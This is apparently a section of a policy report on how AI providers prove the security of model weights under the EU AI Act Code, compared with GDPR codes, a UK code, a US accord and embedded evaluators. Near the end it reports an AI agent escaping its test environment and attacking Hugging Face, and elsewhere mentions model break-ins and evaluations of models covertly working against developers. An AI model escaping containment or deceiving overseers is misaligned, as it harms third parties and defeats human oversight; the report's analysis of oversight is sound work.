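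The main argument for the Code is that the AI Office doesn't depend on providers for income, so it can ask awkward questions without losing a client, and it can back those questions with fines. It also receives the same kinds of documents from every signatory and can compare them, while an auditor bound by confidentiality can't easily share what it learned at a competitor.

But the provider writes those documents, and independence is of limited use to a reader who cannot check them. Gujarat's regulator was also independent of the plants. It received a report every year, believed the reports were unreliable, and gave most of them only a formal review. The AI Office could end up in the same position if it accepts descriptions of security measures for years without testing any.

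For a provider that takes the fines seriously, a signature is more than a promise, because the AI Office can later use the provider's reports against it. A certificate can have a similar effect through the yearly audit. Both effects depend on the company believing that someone will check. Industrial plants in Gujarat, for example, cut their pollution once they expected accurate readings to reach the regulator.

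The most informative document for the AI Office would be a report by competent attackers who had tried to steal the model's weights, were not chosen by the provider, and were paid the same whatever the result. Neither certification nor signing the code guarantees such a report. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but they may not get access to the systems that hold its weights.

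## Schemes that combine a code with outside assessment

A code can require its members to let an outsider check them, which combines the two routes. EU data protection law has allowed this since 2018. The UK has written a security code for AI that might one day lead to certificates, six American companies have promised to hire outside auditors, and Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let evaluators work in their offices. The table shows how these arrangements stood in early December 2026.

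| | EU data protection codes | UK AI security code | US accord | Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the requirements | An industry association, with an authority's approval | The UK government, then the standards body ETSI | The companies | The company and the evaluator, who agree on what to examine |
| Who checks | A monitoring body that the authority accredits | Nobody has to | An auditor that the company hires | Evaluators that the company picks |
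| Who pays | The members | The company, if it hires an assessor | The company | Donors, the company or both |
| Who may publish | The monitoring body, mainly on who complies | Nobody has to report anything | The auditor reports to a board committee | The evaluator, after any redactions by the company |
| What failure costs | Exclusion from the code, and possibly a fine under the law | Nothing directly | Nothing directly | Bad publicity |

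### A code with its own inspectors

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, has a security duty about as loose as the one for AI models. Article 32 requires companies to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk. A company can use either an approved code of conduct or an approved certificate as "an element by which to demonstrate compliance". Neither creates a presumption of compliance, but authorities must consider both when deciding on a fine. A certificate therefore has the same standing as a code, unlike under the AI Act.

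An industry association writes the code, and a national data protection authority approves it. If the code covers several member states, the European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities sit, gives its opinion first. Under Article 41 of the GDPR, the authority accredits a body to monitor whether members comply with the code. That body has to show that it is independent, knows the field, handles complaints openly and has no conflict of interest.

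Suppose a member has promised to close the accounts of departing staff within a day, and the monitoring body finds 40 accounts still open after a month. The body must act, if necessary by suspending the company or excluding it from the code, and must tell the authority what it did and why. The authority can then investigate for itself and fine the company up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the monitoring body ignores the problem, the authority can fine the body up to the same limit. ISO auditors have no such duty to report and don't face this fine.

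The EU Cloud Code of Conduct, which Belgium's authority approved in May 2021, accepts certificates as evidence of compliance. A private body, SCOPE Europe, monitors the code, and the members pay for the monitoring. The code has three levels of compliance, which have the same requirements but differ in the evidence used. At the first level, SCOPE Europe checks a cloud service using the company's own information. At the second, independent certificates or audits support part of the evidence, and at the third they support all of it. A company can reuse an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for this purpose. Customers can look up a service's level in a public register.

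The AI Office could borrow this idea without a new law by asking signatories to mark, for each security measure in a Model Report, whether the evidence comes from their own staff or from an outside assessor. If two reports described the same encryption but only one had outside evidence for it, readers could then see the difference.

Certification under Articles 42 and 43 is a separate option. It covers particular data processing operations, such as those of a payroll service. Accredited private bodies and the authorities can both issue certificates, which last at most three years. A private body must give the authority its reasons for granting or withdrawing a certificate, and the authority can order it to withdraw one. The holder remains fully responsible for complying with the law.

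Few companies have used either codes or certification under the GDPR. The regulation began to apply in May 2018, but the first codes covering several countries came only in 2021, and the first EU-wide certification seal, Europrivacy, in October 2022. At the end of 2024 there was still only a handful of each, besides some national schemes. Two of the cross-border codes are for cloud services. Google, Microsoft and IBM belong to the EU Cloud Code, and Amazon Web Services uses a rival code from the trade association CISPE. Another cross-border code is for firms that run clinical trials for drug makers.

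Cloud companies have an unusual reason to join these schemes. Under the GDPR, their customers may only use suppliers that give sufficient guarantees of data protection, and a supplier can use a code or certificate as evidence of those guarantees. A company that handles data only about its own customers has no buyer asking for such evidence. Model providers are closer to that position when it comes to the security of their weights.

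The AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's monitoring body, a specialist between the company and the authority that looks for breaches of the code before anyone complains. Unlike a monitoring body, though, the AI Office doesn't depend on members' fees.

### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. They include tracking assets, securing infrastructure and suppliers, and disposing safely of data and models. The part on suppliers goes beyond Appendix 4 of the EU Code.

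The UK code is meant for anyone who builds or runs AI, including a shop that adds a chatbot to its website. DSIT describes it as a baseline, and it does not require a company to plan for a well-funded criminal team. A provider could therefore satisfy all 13 principles and still have weaker protection than its own Security Goal under the EU Code would require.

The UK then took the text to ETSI, one of Europe's three official standards organisations, which used it as a basis for the standard EN 304 223. According to DSIT, the government will update the code to match the standard. EN 304 223 is a European Standard but not a harmonised one, because the Commission did not request it for the AI Act's duties on models. A signatory could still cite it as a standard that its measures align with.

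As of December 2026, no public scheme appears to certify companies against the code or the standard. A security firm can compare a company's practices with the 13 principles and write a report, but the report is the firm's own opinion, without the agreed tests and rules behind a Cyber Essentials certificate.

AI security firms could supply some of the assessors. In DSIT's survey of 50 such firms, 92% knew of the code and 86% of the ETSI standard, and half referred to the documents when creating or selling their services. But these firms sell security advice, so their awareness isn't evidence that AI developers follow the code. When the firms were asked what would help them expand, 70% mentioned more client demand and 51% mentioned legislation.

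An earlier UK code shows how this might develop. In October 2018, the government published 13 guidelines for the security of internet-connected consumer devices, and ETSI turned them into a European Standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. Singapore now uses that standard for its security labels. Since April 2024, UK law has required manufacturers to meet three of the guidelines, including a ban on universal default passwords. If the AI code took as long to become law, it would do so in mid-2030, and the law might again cover only the simplest principles.

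### Auditors under the US accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business develops the Grok models, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control at each company: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

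The structure resembles a financial audit but lacks the rules that surround one. US law specifies which accounts listed companies must file, and a public board inspects their auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The companies have agreed to meet and develop standards together.

The companies that signed the AI accord accepted some dates at a meeting with the administration on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have agreed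 minimum standards to audit against.

The accord treats cybersecurity mostly as a matter of what models might do to others. In the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the controls are to monitor models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and to keep them from hacking other systems. The auditor checks whether those controls work. None of the four layers mentions theft of the model weights, so an auditor could do everything the accord requires without checking who can copy the weights.

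There is some overlap, since a control that stops a model from reaching outside systems also makes it harder for the model to copy itself out. The phrase "areas like" is open-ended, so the companies could also include the protection of weights in their January standards. If they did, the same auditor's report could serve as evidence in the EU. But an auditor who has examined only how a model behaves can't say much about how well a company protects its passwords and encryption keys or guards against a bribed engineer.

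The accord creates no new legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the accord carries no penalties for missing a date. Any financial penalty would come from other laws. A company that breaks a public promise could still face a claim for deceptive practices, and states can sue under their own laws. California sued OpenAI in November over 80 incidents that its attorney general regards as showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

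### Evaluators with a desk in the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have started to bring outside evaluators onto their premises. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a team from the nonprofit METR "employee-like access". The six staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

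Anthropic compares the independent evaluators working inside the company to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel isn't perfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A bank can't remove an examiner, who works for the regulator, whereas METR has its access because Anthropic agreed to it.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with a programme that uses four assessors. By then it had also signed the White House accord, and it presents the programme as part of its commitment to independent assessment. The table lists what the evaluators at both companies examine.

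| Company | Evaluator | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk levels, incidents and company practices |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report |
| Anthropic | Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Model evaluations, attacks on models, alignment and safeguards |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
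| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |

The OpenAI arrangements are narrower. Transluce expects six weeks of access to a handful of models from early December, and writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that this isn't comparable to employee-level access. It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI also has to approve the staff Transluce sends.

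Apollo Research may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read the company's internal chat, said Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Limiting free conversation to approved employees would be a serious problem in a security review, because the engineer who knows about a forgotten copy of the weights may well not be among them.

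Companies and evaluators have argued most about publication. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that in early October OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. Anthropic said the account did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

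Anthropic now has three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier have more access and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights and much wider access. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can only redact information in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

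OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms, under which Apollo can't publish what it hears from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

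METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate project on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, was published with most of the evidence that METR found most informative redacted. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

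The evaluators have different sources of funding. METR relies on donations and takes no fee, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Refusing fees removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to soften its criticism.

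Outside evaluators have no common rules on access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU Code calls for "appropriate" access for those who test dangerous capabilities but does not specify what that means. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This would at least let readers compare its terms with those of others that use the standard.

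### Whether any of them check for theft

None of the announced assessments is about protecting model weights. METR's remit at Anthropic is broad enough to include security practices, and METR's staff may notice weaknesses while doing other work. The programme at OpenAI covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring. A provider and its evaluator could agree to add weight security, but they would need different people, since someone good at detecting deception in a model isn't necessarily good at breaking into a data centre.

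The nearest thing to a security test came before either programme began. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for security and for monitoring AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Because Anthropic has a strong security team, this is direct evidence against the EU Code's assumption that a signatory needs outside reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate.

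METR's tester put in less than one person-month of work, though, while the EU Code's minimum team of outside attackers would put in 40 over four months. Apollo Research's pilot is much closer, with six people for four months, or 24 person-months. A provider that can host such a team to study a model's behaviour could also host one to try to steal the weights.

The publication terms would need to change for that kind of test. A public report on how someone almost stole the weights would help other attackers, so the company would have good reason to redact nearly all the evidence. A ban on publishing about internal models, like the one in Transluce's agreement, would also keep evaluators from publishing about tests of unreleased weights, which most need protection. The evaluators could instead give the AI Office the full report, as Transluce gives its own to OpenAI's board committee, and publish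 only which attackers they imitated and whether they succeeded. The AI Office would have to keep the report confidential but, unlike a board committee, could use it to pursue a fine.

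## What providers have chosen, and why

The leading providers have signed the Code or declined to, and several have also collected ordinary certificates.

In September 2026, the European Commission's published list of signatories contained 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, plus xAI, which had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Certificates are harder to trace because companies usually publish them on web pages for customers. The table draws on OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Anthropic's Transparency Hub (a page about its safety practices) and the ISO/IEC 42001 holders that the think tank CEPA names. TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack*, a checklist for software buyers from an anonymous website, is the only source for two of Anthropic's entries.

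| Provider | Safety and Security chapter | What it announced in 2025 | Certificates and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (US) | Signed | – | ISO/IEC 42001 for its cloud business (CEPA) |
| Anthropic (US) | Signed | 21 July: will sign | ISO/IEC 42001 (Anthropic, July 2026); ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2 (TrustAtlas, April 2026) |
| Google (US) | Signed | 30 July: will sign | ISO/IEC 42001 for its cloud business (CEPA) |
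| Microsoft (US) | Signed | July: will probably sign | ISO/IEC 42001 (CEPA) |
| OpenAI (US) | Signed | 11 July: will sign | ISO/IEC 42001 (CEPA); SOC 2 Type 2 (OpenAI, May 2026) |
| xAI (US) | Signed, but no other chapter | 31 July: will sign this chapter | – |
| Meta (US) | Not signed | 18 July: will not sign | – |
| Mistral AI (France) | Signed | – | – |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai (China) | Not signed | – | – |

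A dash in the last column means only that these sources mention no certificate. Alibaba, for example, very likely holds several, because it runs a large cloud business and cloud customers expect them.

Smaller companies without a systemic-risk model can leave out the Safety and Security chapter, and the list doesn't show which ones did. The number of companies bound by the chapter could therefore be well below 22.

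### Who has moved since 2025

None of the leading providers has changed its position on the Code. The list that the European Commission (2025) published in early August 2025 already included Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and its note that xAI had signed only one chapter was the same as it is now.

There has been more change among small companies. The list had 28 full signatories in April 2026, according to an earlier copy of the European Commission's page. By September, eight had left the list, including Lawise, Accexible and Virtuo Turing, and one, AI Studio Delta, had joined. The Commission gives no reason for the changes. Its enforcement powers began in August, which may have led some firms to reconsider. Some may also have realised that they only build on other companies' models, in which case they were never providers and had no provider duties to show compliance with.

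Meta has signed a different EU code, which covers labelling AI-generated content and not the protection of model weights. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, presents the decision as a continuation of labelling work the company began in February 2024. PPC Land, a marketing news site, noted that Meta announced the decision five days before the labelling rules became binding and used the second half of the announcement to warn about those rules.

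Meta's situation has changed more than its position since it refused the Code in July 2025. It was then best known for publishing its models' weights. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) describes a more mixed recent record, in which the company published the weights of a small model but withheld those of its flagship. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude, without saying whether the weights will be public. That choice affects some of Meta's documentation duties under the AI Act, but Constantin goes too far in writing that it decides what Meta owes. If Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta claims, it almost certainly has systemic risk, and Meta must secure it under Article 55 whatever the licence. Meta therefore probably has more to protect now than when it refused the Code, and it still has to make its own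 case that its protection is adequate.

### Nobody could choose an EU certificate

The EU had no certification scheme for AI models when the companies signed the Code, and it still has none. Their signatures are therefore not evidence that providers prefer a code to certification. Their preference would show only once both were available, for instance in whether signatories left the Code after a scheme opened.

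Meta is the only company that publicly rejected the Code. In its statement, as quoted in the press, it did not mention certificates or any other way of showing compliance.

All six holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that CEPA names, or their parent companies, have signed the Code, so none of the six has treated certification as a substitute for it. CEPA's list may well be incomplete, and other companies may hold certificates without having signed the Code.

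### The reasons they gave

OpenAI was the quickest to announce its choice. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, published one day after the Code, the company described the Code as a framework for complying with the AI Act and said that signing reinforced measures it already had, such as its 2023 Preparedness Framework. It would sign only if the AI Board approved the text in its adequacy assessment. Much of the post was about business in the EU, whose countries were among OpenAI's largest markets, and the company offered governments help with data centres, schools and start-up funds. A year later, in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI repeated its support and asked for rules that are "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based".

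Anthropic justified its choice on principle. It had long argued that AI companies should document how they assess and reduce risks, and it said that the Code's mandatory frameworks build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. It also praised flexibility and gave an example from security. Its latest update to that policy had clarified which attackers one of its security standards covers, based on a better understanding of the threats and of what its models can do.

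Anthropic's statement is the only one from the companies that touches on how a provider decides whom to defend against. The final Code lets signatories make that decision through the Security Goal, while the March 2025 draft would have tied them to RAND's SL3. Anthropic's reason therefore fits the final text much better than the draft. A company that can change which attackers it defends against can lower its standard as well as raise it.

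Google agreed to sign, but with more reluctance. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, the company said it hoped the Code would give Europeans access to good AI tools, but worried about departures from EU copyright law, "steps that slow approvals" and "requirements that expose trade secrets". It promised to work with the AI Office to keep the Code proportionate.

Meta refused to sign the Code and xAI agreed to sign only one chapter, and both gave blunt reasons. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (quoted in Geek News Central, 2025). He objected that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI said that it supported AI safety and would sign the safety and security chapter, but called the other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation"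 and the copyright provisions an over-reach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

These are public statements by companies that were about to be regulated, so they are likely to contain the reasons that sound best. They are mostly about the Code as a whole, so a company might have signed or refused because of copyright and hardly thought about the security of its weights. xAI's position on security is the clearest, because it accepted the security chapter and rejected the rest.

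xAI's choice also says something about Meta. Meta could have signed the same chapter alone. That it didn't suggests either that its objections went beyond copyright or that it saw too little benefit in a partial signature. Kaplan's statement doesn't settle which.

### Legal certainty and closer scrutiny

The European Commission says the Code gives providers more legal certainty with less administrative work. OpenAI made its signing of the Code conditional on the AI Board's approval, which suggests that it wanted these benefits. It would have had no reason to wait for approval if it had wanted only good publicity.

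Meta, however, gave legal uncertainty as its reason for refusing the same text. Both companies could be right. Suppose the law requires seven measures, the Code requires ten, and a company has eight in place. If it signs, it complies with the law but breaks its commitments, and the AI Office has said that it will focus on whether signatories keep them. If it doesn't sign, it has to persuade the AI Office that seven are enough, without knowing whether the Office agrees. Signing therefore gives more certainty to a company that already does nearly everything in the Code, but a company that thinks the Code asks for too much risks breaking its commitments if it signs.

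Providers may also have signed the Code to avoid the extra questions that the Commission has said non-signatories can expect. The think tank interface wrote that other ways of showing compliance may face more scrutiny, which would make the Code the practical path for most providers. The companies decided before any enforcement had taken place, so they could only guess how much more scrutiny they would face if they didn't sign.

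The evidence since August 2026 is mixed. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent humans or AI from stealing a model. She added that some providers had not received this request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Signatories were promised roughly this treatment, but she didn't say that these providers were signatories, and a provider can talk to the Commission without signing the code.

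The copyright requests went to more than 30 companies, so at least nine recipients were not on the September list of signatories, even if everyone on the list received one. Chinese companies were among the recipients of the August requests, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), and none of the leading Chinese companies has signed. This fits the Commission's warning, but the copyright requests were about missing training-data summaries, and the Commission would have had reason to send them even without the Code.

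Signing didn't spare companies from Commission scrutiny after an incident. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* quotes a Commission spokesman who said that it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins, and in November both companies received further questions. A signatory might still be better off than a non-signatory after the same incident, but no leading non-signatory is publicly known to have had one under the new powers, so nobody can compare the two.

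### Cost, secrecy and politics

Cost explains little about the largest companies' choices, because either route costs them a tiny fraction of turnover. They also had experience writing the kind of documents required. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), which compares companies' practices with the Code, lists published safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Meta's is dated 14 July 2025, four days before the company refused the Code, so it did not refuse in order to avoid writing one.

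The same comparison lists no framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. These companies would have had to create one from scratch, so cost may have mattered more to them. This is a guess, because little is known about their reasons. DeepSeek also publishes its weights, which makes a commitment to protect them less relevant, but Mistral AI publishes many of its weights too and has signed the Code.

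American companies now have another reason to stay in the EU Code. California requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework on catastrophic risks, so leaving the Code would now save them less work. OpenAI uses one document for both California and the Code, and Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet the California law. California adopted the law only in September 2025, after the companies had signed the Code, so it can't have been their reason for signing.

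Google was worried about secrecy but still signed the Code of Practice. Refusing would not have kept its defences hidden from the AI Office. No company said that it signed to avoid showing its defences to assessors, though a company with that motive would be unlikely to say so publicly.

Politics probably played some part in Meta's refusal to sign the Code. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 30 July that Meta was the only American technology giant to have refused so far, and Kaplan's complaint was as much about Europe's direction as about the text. But Meta has signed the EU's labelling code, so it isn't opposed to every EU code. It isn't opposed to outside checks either, since it has joined the White House accord, which includes a promise to hire an outside auditor but, unlike the Code, isn't tied to a law with fines.

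Signing also gave companies some influence. Google said it would push for a proportionate Code, and signatories have a seat in the taskforce that discusses how to apply it. OpenAI was trying to win contracts from European governments and had expressed interest in the EU's planned "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing centres, so refusing the EU's own code would have been awkward.

### A code for the regulator and a certificate for the customer?

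Many signatories of the Code also hold certificates, and some evidence suggests that they use the Code to satisfy the regulator and certificates to satisfy customers. TrustAtlas advises buyers to start by asking any AI supplier for its latest SOC 2 Type 2 report. Anthropic keeps its audit documents on its Trust Center, a site for customers and other outsiders.

As a customer, Anthropic also requires suppliers that store or process its data to have a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. The Code lets Anthropic skip an outside review if it decides its own expertise makes one unnecessary, but Anthropic doesn't give its suppliers that option.

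OpenAI's choice of standards supports the same conclusion. The company describes its security programme as "aligned with" four ISO standards: ISO/IEC 27001 and standards for cloud services, personal data in public clouds, and privacy management. The last three matter a great deal to a business that uploads its files to ChatGPT, but they add little to the protection of model weights.

The division is not strict in either direction, however. OpenAI put this list and its SOC 2 evaluations in the document that serves as the public summary of its framework under the Code, so it is also offering them to the regulator. On a help page, OpenAI also refers customers with questions about the AI Act to that document. Customers have their own duties under the Act when they build products on a model, so they care about the provider's compliance too.

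The certificates are better understood as a foundation that both customers and regulators ask about. The companies answer the Code's questions about model weights by describing their own measures, but they don't name an outsider who has checked them.

### What two companies publish as proof

What OpenAI and Anthropic publish about their own security is the clearest evidence of how signatories use their certificates. OpenAI released its governance framework on 28 May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), about ten months after it signed the Code. The framework's stated goals are to protect model weights, training data and customer data from "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise", but they don't specify a class of attacker. For weights, the framework lists encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person, and detailed logs.

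The certificates serve as supporting evidence. A company can call itself "aligned with" ISO/IEC 27001 without the auditor's confirmation that certification requires. A SOC 2 Type 2 report comes from outside accountants, but the framework doesn't specify which systems they examined or whether they found exceptions. OpenAI adds that "independent assessments validate effectiveness" without naming the assessors in that passage. A reader can't tell from this whether anyone outside the company has checked the controls on the weights. The AI Office should be able to, because it receives the full version and can ask for the reports.

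Anthropic claims more for certification than the standard supports. Its Transparency Hub, updated on 23 July 2026, describes accredited certifications as "independent validation of our risk frameworks" and gives ISO/IEC 42001 as the example, but auditors for that standard don't judge whether a company has set its threshold for a dangerous model in the right place. Anthropic links the certificate to voluntary pledges, such as the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and the commitments from the AI summit in Seoul, but not to the EU Code. The controls it describes for model weights are much like OpenAI's, with two people required for access and each user's permission checked individually.

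OpenAI cites its audits in a document written partly for the EU, while Anthropic cites its certificate mainly to show the public its good conduct. Neither company claims that its certificates prove a well-funded criminal team could not access its model weights, and none of those certificates would prove it.

Companies' published descriptions of their security are also only their own accounts. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that the environments of its frontier models are "continuously monitored". In mid-July an agent running on two of its models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's statement may have been accurate, since monitoring can detect an escape without preventing it, but the AI Office would have learned more from a test of the environment than from the description.
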